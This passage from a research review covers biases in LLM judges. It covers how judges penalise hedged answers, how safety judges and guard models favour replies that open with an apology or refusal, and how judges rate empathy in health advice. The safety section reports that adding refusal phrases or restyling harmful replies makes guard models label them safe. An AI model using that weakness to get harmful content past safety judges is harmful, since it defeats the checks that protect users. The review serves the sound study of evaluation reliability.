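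| Judge | Both plain | Hedge on correct answer | Hedge on wrong answer | Hedge on both | Certainty marker on correct answer | Flip rate, hedge on correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% | 67.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 70.4% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 6.8% |
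| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 5.6% |

The Bradley–Terry formula with a tone term describes most of these results well. If all pairs had the same gap in strength, GPT-4o's accuracy of 93.3% would correspond to a gap of 2.63 units. A hedge on the correct answer reduces the gap to 2.02 and a hedge on the wrong answer raises it to 3.23, so the hedge has a weight of about −0.6 in both cases. For Llama-3-8B, the two estimates are −1.3 and −1.6. The fit is poorest for GPT-4 Turbo, where the estimates are −0.7 and −0.4.

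The tests of emotional tone had no comparison like the column with hedges on both answers. In that column, every judge's accuracy was within four points of its accuracy on plain pairs. So the hedges did not make the correct answers harder to recognise, and the losses in the second column come from the judges' reaction to the hedge.

Markers of certainty also lower an answer's score, though less than hedges do. This could be because they were inserted clumsily. One of the paper's examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which few human graders would like either. In any case, the judges in EMBER favored plain statements most, so the results don't show a preference for words like "undoubtedly".

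Human graders hardly reacted to the markers. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the factual questions to nine people in three groups, one for each version. The graders' accuracy was 87.3% on both plain answers and answers marked as certain, and 87.0% on hedged ones. Each figure rests on only 300 judgments, so the study could have missed a difference of about five points. It would probably have caught a drop as large as GPT-4o's, which was about ten points on hedged answers across all 2,000 questions. But the graders only had to check each answer against the correct one. People seem to be more swayed by tone when they have to find the errors themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and missed more of their factual errors.

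### A penalty that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tried to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but found something different. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each written in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer appears in an assertive and a hedged style, for a total of 320 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 5,120 items. The answers they call assertive simply state the answer, as in EMBER's plain version. The hedged ones open with "I think", "probably" or an equivalent in the other languages. Fixed templates produce every sentence.

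The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a single prompt that included the reference answer. In a pilot with 80 items from five questions, it accepted 19 of the 20 correct plain answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik checked the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread. They rewrote the templates in simpler language and added automatic checks for faults such as duplicates, text in the wrong script and wrong answers that accidentally contained the right one.

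On the full benchmark, the pointwise penalty disappeared. The judge was right on 99.8% of items in both styles, and accepted 1,278 of the 1,280 correct plain answers and 1,279 of the 1,280 correct hedged ones. Hedging does not seem to have caused any of the ten remaining errors. Seven come from a question where the benchmark counts "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

It is less clear how much of the original gap the faulty templates caused, because the full benchmark also has 64 times as many questions as the pilot, and Datta and Baitalik do not report running the old templates on the new questions. They call the pilot effect largely an artefact of how they built the benchmark, but their inspection of the errors showed only that template problems explain at least part of it.

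The result still seems hard to reconcile with EMBER, in which GPT-4o flipped 19.8% of its verdicts on one set of hedged answers. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the hedges, since "I cannot provide a definitive answer" partly withdraws an answer and "I think" does not. But the judges, questions and prompts also differ, and nobody has tested both sets of hedges on the same answers with the same judge.

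Hedges had a large effect on pairwise judgments, in which the judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie. The answers appeared in random order.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct answer, plain wrong answer | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge chose the plain one over the hedged one in 99.7% of cases, although it could have declared a tie. When both were wrong, it chose the plain one in 89% of cases. It almost never chose a wrong plain answer over a correct hedged one.

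### Tie-breaker and penalty

A penalty for hedging makes a correct answer lose marks or fail even when the judge sees it alone, while a tie-breaker only decides between answers that are otherwise about equal. The weight a judge gives to hedges can act as either, depending on its size. In an invented example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the plain answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the hedged answer is "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra".

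Suppose a correct answer has a strength of 6, a wrong one has a strength of −6, and a hedge changes the strength by g. In pointwise scoring, the judge accepts any answer with a positive total. In pairwise judging, it picks the answer with the higher total. The outcomes for a small and a large g are as follows:

| What the judge sees | g = −0.2 | g = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer alone | Accepts (6) | Accepts (6) |
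| Hedged correct answer alone | Accepts (5.8) | Rejects (−2) |
| Both correct answers | Picks plain (6 against 5.8) | Picks plain (6 against −2) |
| Hedged "Canberra" and plain "Sydney" | Picks hedged (5.8 against −6) | Picks hedged (−2 against −6) |

The judge with the small weight grades both answers correctly and still picks the plain one every time. The figure of 1,276 out of 1,280 therefore measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. Only the second row distinguishes a tie-breaker from a penalty, and in that row GPT-4o-mini behaved like the judge with the small weight. The ties between wrong answers do not fit the formula, because a constant weight should break those ties too. GPT-4o-mini may have chosen a tie to indicate that neither answer was correct.

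Four other judges show a similar contrast between the two formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older models. They took the answer that a judge ranked lower in each pair, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite it in an authoritative and persuasive tone, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The rewrite flipped 35.5% of pairwise verdicts on average. When the judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7, the order of the two scores flipped in 9.0% of cases.

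The 35.5% probably overstates the effect of confidence. Tripathi and colleagues also had o3-mini rewrite the answers in dense academic language and in a very polite, supportive tone, and these rewrites flipped 35.2% and 34.9% of the pairwise verdicts. Three such different styles are unlikely to have the same effect by chance, so the cause is more likely something the rewrites share, such as the better prose of a newer model. A neutral rewrite by o3-mini would have shown how much that contributes.

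Their other experiment is easier to interpret because it used tasks with formatting rules that a program can check. When two answers followed all the rules, the judges gave them the same score in 85 to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues then took pairs in which one answer broke at least one of the three rules, and made that answer assertive. In pairwise comparisons, the two larger judges often preferred it to the correct answer, especially when it broke only one or two rules. Their separate scores still ranked the correct answer higher. A tone that breaks ties can therefore also overturn a small difference in quality. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, the difference between a right and a wrong fact was too large for tone to overturn.

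All five judges in EMBER preferred plain answers to hedged ones, so GPT-4o-mini is not alone in this preference. Its near-perfect consistency might be unusual, though, and so might its indifference to hedges in pointwise scoring. None of these experiments includes a model from 2026. Benchmarks in which one answer is clearly better can't fill this gap, because a judge that favours confident wording only when answers are otherwise equal does well on them. Zhou and colleagues report that in JudgeBiasBench, confident wording in the worse answer turned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong and 68.4% of Prometheus-7B's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 95% on the confidence test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). Neither Claude result rules out a strong preference for confident wording between equally good answers.

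Judges do penalize hedging in pointwise scoring when they have no reference answer and use a finer scale. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models act as interviewers. The researchers wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 common job-interview questions, one with hedges and one without. Each mock interview drew ten questions, and each model rated 20 interviews in each style on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20% below the 3.28 average for unhedged answers. (The abstract gives 25.6% because it divides the difference by the lower score.) All seven models gave the hedged candidates lower scores, and they recommended rejection more often.

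Penalising hedges is less clearly a bias in an interview than in a trivia question, since employers may want a candidate to sound sure of the subject. The hedges also included "sort of" and "kind of", which can make it unclear what a candidate claims to have done. But Kharchenko and colleagues point out that penalising hedges may disadvantage women, an effect that factual benchmarks do not show. In one earlier study of job interviews, women used slightly more hedges than men (22.1 per thousand words against 20.3).

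### When a hedge is the better answer

A judge is right to prefer the unhedged answer only when the evidence for it is strong. A hedge understates a settled fact, but an answer based on weak evidence should include one.

The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, makes this precise. An answer that gives a claim the probability p scores ln(p) if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false. Suppose that readers take a plain statement to mean 99% and a hedged one to mean 70%. If the claim is true, the plain answer scores −0.01 and the hedged one −0.36, so the plain answer wins by a little. If the claim is false, the scores are −4.61 and −1.20, and the hedged answer wins by a lot. When the evidence gives the claim a probability π, the plain answer has the higher expected score only if

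0.347π > 3.401(1 − π)

which means that π must be above about 91%. The threshold depends on what readers take the two phrasings to mean, but some threshold always exists.

A judge that applied this score would choose differently from one that always prefers confidence, but not on every question:

| The claim | Judge that always prefers confidence | Judge that applies the score |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be true | Plain answer | Plain answer |
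| Known to be false | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
| 70% likely on the evidence | Plain answer | Hedged answer |

On claims known to be true, both judges pick the plain answer every time. A test of only such claims cannot distinguish a bias from a sensible preference for informative answers, however many items it has. All 1,276 verdicts in PolyJudge-Uncertain are on such claims (the first row). Datta and Baitalik describe their result as a preference for a certain answer format in short factual questions, not a general bias against hedging.

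Their pairs of wrong answers belong to the second row and are more revealing. A judge that applied the score would have chosen the hedged answer, but GPT-4o-mini chose it only 30 times and the plain answer 116 times. This suggests a bias towards confidence that is real but weak, since the other 1,134 pairs were ties.

Without a reference answer, a judge also has a statistical reason to be wary of hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40.2% of the time when they did not. The signal is weak, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge at all. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, guessing that the less certain one is wrong is correct only 56% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss. A judge that knows nothing else can still use this signal when two answers contradict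 each other, but not when they make the same claim, because then both are right or both are wrong.

A judge also can't read a fixed probability from a particular hedge. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged this for each hedge. For GPT-5, the average from one set of questions differed from the confidence behind the same hedge by 0.11 on new questions from that set and by 0.26 on other sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ranked their hedges fairly consistently from one set to another, but for most of them much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the markers, so the presence of a hedge is more reliable information than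 its wording. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when "no hedge" was left out.

Some evaluators tell judges to reward caution. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical answer 1 point for false certainty about an ambiguous case, 2 for a generic hedge such as advice to see a doctor, and 3 for naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which concerns conversations between people who disagree, tells its judge to award up to 4 points for hedging phrases such as "I think" and "it depends". By contrast, *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) uses a judge to detect failures to affirm human rights and hedging on questions about them, where hedging means giving an opposing view rather than marking a claim as uncertain. All three set a standard in advance, so a high score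 for caution under the first two would reflect the judge's instructions rather than a bias of its own.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) comes closest to testing caution in medicine. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether clinical answers were unsafe and overconfident. Three physicians then rated three sets of answers without seeing the model's labels. One set had 120 answers balanced across models and prompts, one had 90 answers, including many that GPT-5.4-nano flagged as dangerous and a second judge did not, and one had 72 answers with more unsafe ones. This design can show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient about overconfidence, but it can't isolate the effect of a hedge because the answers came from different models and prompts and also differed in content.

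No controlled experiment seems to show a judge preferring the hedged version of an otherwise identical answer, though one may exist for legal or contested questions. The clinical rubric could be the basis for one. Doctors could choose cases in which a key test result is missing and write three versions of each answer: one certain, one with a generic hedge and one that names the missing result. The same judge would also compare plain and hedged statements of settled medical facts. If it chose the certain version in both groups, it would be biased towards confidence. If it chose the hedged versions only where the evidence was missing, its preference for plain answers to trivia questions would look sensible. Naming the missing result adds information as well as a hedge, so the fairest test of tone compares the certain version with the generic hedge.

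## Apologies in safety judging

LLM judges often give factual answers lower scores when they sound emotional or unsure, but in safety comparisons most judges from 2024 favored replies that apologized. A safety judge decides whether a reply to a risky request is harmful, or which of two replies is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether adding an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged reply changes these verdicts.

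Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. Five older models replied to them, which gave 2,303 pairs of replies. Two outside experts labelled the safer reply in the 1,152 pairs on child sexual abuse material, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. The 11 judges came from five model families. They were instructed to choose the safer reply or declare a tie, without explaining the verdict.

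The apology was one fixed sentence in which the chatbot expressed regret and said it could not respond. The full original reply followed, so a harmful reply remained just as harmful.

### The two tests

In the first test, called tie detection, the judge compares a reply with an apologetic copy of the same reply. The correct verdict is always a tie. The result is a net preference, the percentage of comparisons that the copy wins minus the percentage that the original wins. It runs from −100 to 100. A judge that always calls a tie gets 0, but so does a judge that splits its mistakes evenly between the two.

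The second test is closer to how developers use judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of replies from two different models, added the apology to every reply from one model, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They repeated this for the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, the judges saw each pair in both orders.

The table includes a second cue, a friendly closing sentence that offers further help. The last column shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels on the unaltered pairs.

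| Judge | Apology, net preference | Apology, win-rate shift | Offer of help, net preference | Offer of help, win-rate shift | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −14 | 0 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | −1 | −1 | 66% |
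| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −17 | −1 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo must have chosen it in at least 97% of comparisons, even though it could have declared a tie. Command R Plus declared a tie almost every time, while the smaller Command R strongly preferred the original. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not explain Command R's preference. It may have reacted to the contradiction between announcing a refusal and then answering, but it penalised fake citations just as much (−48), so it may simply be biased against some kinds of added text.

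The win-rate shifts are smaller but still well beyond chance for most judges. When the researchers sent the same prompts again, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points.

### Why the effect shrinks between different replies

Like other cues, an apology matters most when two replies are otherwise close, and a reply and its apologetic copy differ only in the apology. The Bradley–Terry formula with a tone term can produce both of GPT-4o's results with a single weight. If a tie counts as half a win, a net preference of 83 means the apologetic copy wins 91.5% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 2.4 units.

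Now suppose that two models' replies always differ by 3.4 units, and that each model has the stronger reply half the time. Without apologies, each model wins 50% of the comparisons. If one model apologises every time, its chance of winning changes as follows:

| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| It has the stronger reply | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| It has the weaker reply | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Average | 50% | 63.3% |

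The average rises by 13 points, as GPT-4o's did. Real pairs differ by varying amounts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the shift can be smaller even if the judge gives the apology just as much weight when the replies differ. Part of the drop also comes from the difference in scale, because a net preference can reach 100, while a win rate that starts at 50% can rise by at most 50 points.

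The shift does not reveal whether the apology only broke ties between equally safe replies or also made harmful replies beat harmless ones.

### Apology as a learned sign of safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that models usually apologize when they refuse unsafe requests. A judge that has seen many such refusals learns to associate apologies with safety, and then treats an apology as a sign of safety even when a harmful reply follows.

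Offers of further help are also common after refusals, yet they had little effect, probably because models also make them after answering a request in full. As an invented example, suppose that an apology opens 50 of every 100 safe replies and 1 of every 100 harmful ones, while an offer of help closes 30 of every 100 safe replies and 25 of every 100 harmful ones. The apology is then 50 times as common in safe replies as in harmful ones, and the offer only 1.2 times as common. A judge that had learned these frequencies would give the apology a large weight and the offer almost none. This doesn't explain why GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet were biased against the offer in tie detection.

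Unlike *Safer or Luckier?*, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined training data. It studied guard models, which are safety judges that developers train to filter harmful content. In WildGuardMix, a public training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A model trained on either set has almost no examples to teach it that a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

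Feng and colleagues inserted three refusal phrases, one at a time, at the start of 282 harmful replies, and counted the replies for which at least one phrase changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. They did the same with three neutral sentences as a control.

| Guard model | Training data | Flipped by a refusal phrase | Flipped by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
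| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2, the third training set, includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that often do something other than refuse, such as explain a danger or suggest an alternative. The two guards trained on it or on data derived from it hardly reacted more to refusals than to neutral sentences, as the learned-sign explanation predicts. But the guards also differ in other ways, such as the models they started from, so only training the same model on each set would settle how much the data matter.

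The experiment also helps to separate regret from refusal, which the sentence in *Safer or Luckier?* combined. An apology alone flipped 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, a plain refusal 21.4%, and an apologetic refusal 37.7%. The refusal had the larger effect, but the apology strengthened it considerably. For the other four guards, adding the apology to the refusal changed the rate by at most about three points, and in one case lowered it. The 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo therefore probably reflect the announced refusal as much as the apologetic tone.

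But in many cases, the phrase seems to lower a judge's estimate of harm without making it classify the reply as a refusal. WildGuard gives separate verdicts on harm and refusal. When a phrase changed its verdict on a harmful reply from harmful to unharmful, the phrase also changed its other verdict to refusal in 62% of cases. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, another guard model, the figure was 19%.

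Some researchers have hand-coded the same shortcut. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) describes a detector that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of certain phrases, some of which begin with an apology. The detector found more refusals than human annotators did and agreed with their majority label on only 80% of replies.

### Agreement with people does not predict robustness

Developers usually choose a safety judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Command R Plus, the most robust judge in tie detection, shares last place in agreement at 62%. Llama 3 70B ranks first at 71%, despite a net preference of 66 for apologies. Across the 11 judges, agreement correlates only weakly (about 0.14) with how much an apology shifts the win rate. In tie detection the correlation is about 0.5, so judges that agreed more with people were, if anything, more easily swayed, though with 11 judges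 this could be chance.

This pattern would make sense if apologies were common in the safer replies. A judge that relied on apologies would then often be right even if it could not detect harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the hypothetical case of a test set in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. High agreement on that set could not show whether a judge detects harm or only apologies.

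The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because the annotators and the judges had different instructions for equally safe replies. The annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written reply, whereas the judges had to declare a tie. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have disagreed with some labels.

Other tests also show that a judge can agree well with human labels and still react strongly to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model restyle 100 replies, half of them harmful, and asked people to label the new versions. The new labels matched the old ones almost perfectly. WildGuard had the highest accuracy on the originals (93%), but the share of harmful replies it missed rose from 2% to 12% when they were rewritten in a narrative style. For the judge from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the share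 rose from 12% to 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, from 6,442 samples checked by people, that safety judges do only slightly better than chance on average when someone is trying to make a model misbehave.

### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, a vote among several of them might cancel the errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels, each deciding by majority. The first contained the larger model from each family, and the second contained the smaller models. The third had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen because they were robust and agreed with people, and because the last two reacted in opposite ways to the order of the replies. The third panel was the most robust in both tests and greatly reduced the effects, with 70% agreement, but apologies and the order of the replies still influenced its verdicts.

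The remaining effect of apologies is unsurprising, because two of the panel's three judges tend to choose apologetic copies. Suppose Command R Plus always declares a tie, and the other two either choose the apologetic copy or declare a tie. Claude 3 Sonnet then chooses the apologetic copy in 46% of comparisons and Llama 3 70B in 66%. The panel chooses it only when both do, which happens in about 30% of comparisons if their votes are independent, and in 46% if Sonnet chooses it only where Llama does. Replacing Command R Plus with Command R, which tends to choose against apologetic copies, would not change the panel's choice in those cases, because the other two would outvote it.

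Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies to a set of requests, some of which asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies to those advice requests unsafe, while the other judges did not. A majority vote hides this difference and applies whichever standard most of the judges share.

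### Tests of newer judges

The result has only partly replicated with newer judges. In the closest test, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text before or after 600 existing replies, half of them harmful, and used pointwise judging. One of the additions was an apologetic refusal. The table shows how many correct "unsafe" verdicts the refusal changed to "safe", and how often each judge gave inconsistent verdicts when it judged identical text three times.

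| Judge | Changed to "safe" | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o mini, the only model in both studies, was again easily swayed, this time into accepting harmful replies. With the apologetic refusal added, it also contradicted itself 10.0% of the time, up from 0.5%. Most of the changed verdicts were still systematic, because the rate was 18.2% when Zhou, Ye and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. But the added text also changed the context for the content that followed, so the apology may not account for the whole effect.

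The general prompt already told GPT-4o mini that harmful detail after a refusal counts as unsafe. A shorter prompt, which told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, removed most of the effect. But Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, largely kept applying their default standard of what is unsafe when the prompt defined it differently. An instruction to ignore an apology may be easier to follow because it does not require the judge to abandon that standard.

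Cautious wording can also make a judge stricter. With a disclaimer before the harmful replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged ten that it had previously missed and still flagged all those it had caught before. With a moralising ending, Llama Guard 4 flagged 16 that it had previously missed. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step help with a deceptive advertising campaign because the reply ended with a section on ethics, which nobody had added to test the judge.

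The low rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are encouraging, but they do not show that these models would declare a tie between a reply and its apologetic copy. A preference too weak to change a pointwise verdict can still decide nearly every close pair, as GPT-4o mini's preference for unhedged answers did. No one seems to have repeated the tie-detection or win-rate test on judges from 2026, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested no frontier model even in the pointwise format. Recent work on newer judges tends to vary something else. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, for instance, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy but kept the judged behaviour the same.

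Apologies may also be becoming a less reliable sign of safety. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models, most of them recent, refuse harmful requests. The models softened their refusals mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative, and less by attending to the user's feelings or self-image. If judges learn from such replies, apologies should gradually influence them less, but a suggested alternative could start to make harmful replies look safe instead.

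## Empathy in health and personal advice

A kind sentence to a frightened patient can be part of a good answer, so people who evaluate medical, mental-health or relationship advice often have LLM judges score empathy alongside accuracy or safety. A judge can go wrong by rating empathy differently from people, or by letting warm wording raise its scores for accuracy and safety, which psychologists call a halo effect. Several studies have compared judges' empathy ratings with people's, but there seems to be no controlled test of the halo effect in medical or personal advice.

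### Agreement with people

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. It collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. The paper reports agreement as weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The measure gives partial credit for near misses.

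The median over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. The table shows six of the questions.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
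| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

With a kappa of 0.60, Gemini is not quite as reliable as an expert. The 0.60 measures its agreement with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. If kappa behaved like a correlation, a fourth expert as good as the other three would reach about 0.68 against that median.

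Gemini did well on explicit features of the text, such as questions and advice. It did worst at noticing when a supporter dismissed the other person's feelings. Dismissive remarks may be rare in these conversations, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts still reached a kappa of 0.49 on the same conversations. This makes Gemini an unreliable judge for finding hurtful replies.

The choice of people to compare the judge with also matters. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one of the four collections, the people who asked for support also rated the replies. On six of its nine questions, their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (a median of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that support seekers and crowdworkers both rated generously out of politeness. Even so, a judge that agrees with experts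 may not reliably show how users feel.

Simple percentages can overstate agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and two experts judged whether counsellors' replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. They agreed in 78 to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. At 87% agreement, a kappa of 0.39 or less means that chance alone would produce at least 78% agreement, because nearly all the labels are the same. The wording of the criteria probably matters too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) mentions an earlier mental-health study in which judges and people agreed very little, and suggests that its ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may be the cause.

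### Good replies and better ones

Judges seem better at telling good replies from bad ones than at comparing two good ones. The clearest example is *EmplifAI* (She, Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues, 2026), a study of Japanese conversations about living with a chronic illness. Four language models each wrote 100 short dialogues between a patient and a supporter. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and three crowdworkers scored each one on the same criteria.

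| Writer of the dialogues | Empathy, judge | Empathy, people | Sense of security, judge | Sense of security, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek (32B) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp (13B), fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow (8B), fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

The judge gave all of o3-pro's dialogues full marks for empathy, while people rated them no higher than DeepSeek's. The judge's average was 0.97 points above the human average, though the gap may be 0.67 because the human average is 4.33 in another of the paper's tables. For the other three models, the judge's empathy scores correlated with the crowdworkers' at 0.46 to 0.72. A correlation can't be calculated for o3-pro because the judge gave all its dialogues the same score.

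The researchers read the dialogues on which the judge and the crowdworkers differed most. The replies by o3-pro were polite, correct and constructive, but they offered solutions before acknowledging the patient's distress. One pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it was not too late to correct it. When asked to explain its scores, Gemini cited the replies' formality, accuracy and suitable advice. A model's explanation of its own verdict is weak evidence of what caused that verdict, but here the explanation fits the scores. If it is accurate, correctness raised the judge's empathy scores, a halo effect that is the reverse of the usual concern that an empathetic tone raises scores for correctness.

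*The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ceiling in medicine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis, covering 156 combinations of illness, age, sex, education and region. The same models then scored the speeches from 1 to 3 for affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the patient's situation). Cognitive empathy scores averaged about 2.8 to 3.0 in every patient group, which leaves little room for differences.

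Four members of the research team also rated speeches by GPT-4o, ten for each of four patient groups. GPT-4o scored these speeches significantly higher than the human raters did in all four groups and on both kinds of empathy. Claude's average scores did not differ significantly from the human averages, but with so few speeches, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. GPT-4o's high scores could reflect a preference for its own style, since it was rating its own writing. General leniency is at least part of the reason, because GPT-4o rated affective empathy about 0.3 points higher than Claude did, regardless of who wrote the speech.

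The two judges also disagreed about which speeches were the most empathetic, with a correlation below 0.5, whereas GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed fairly well in the study by Kumar and colleagues. The material probably explains much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues used conversations between people, which ranged from attentive to dismissive, while all the speeches came from two capable models with the same instructions. Raters who agree about large differences can still disagree about small ones. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports the same pattern for people and a language model. The odds that people agreed with the model about which of two conversations was more empathic rose by about 15% for each additional point between the model's scores.

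The judges in the studies by Kumar et al., Yao et al. and She et al. all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better at distinguishing good replies.

### Acknowledgement, support and endorsement

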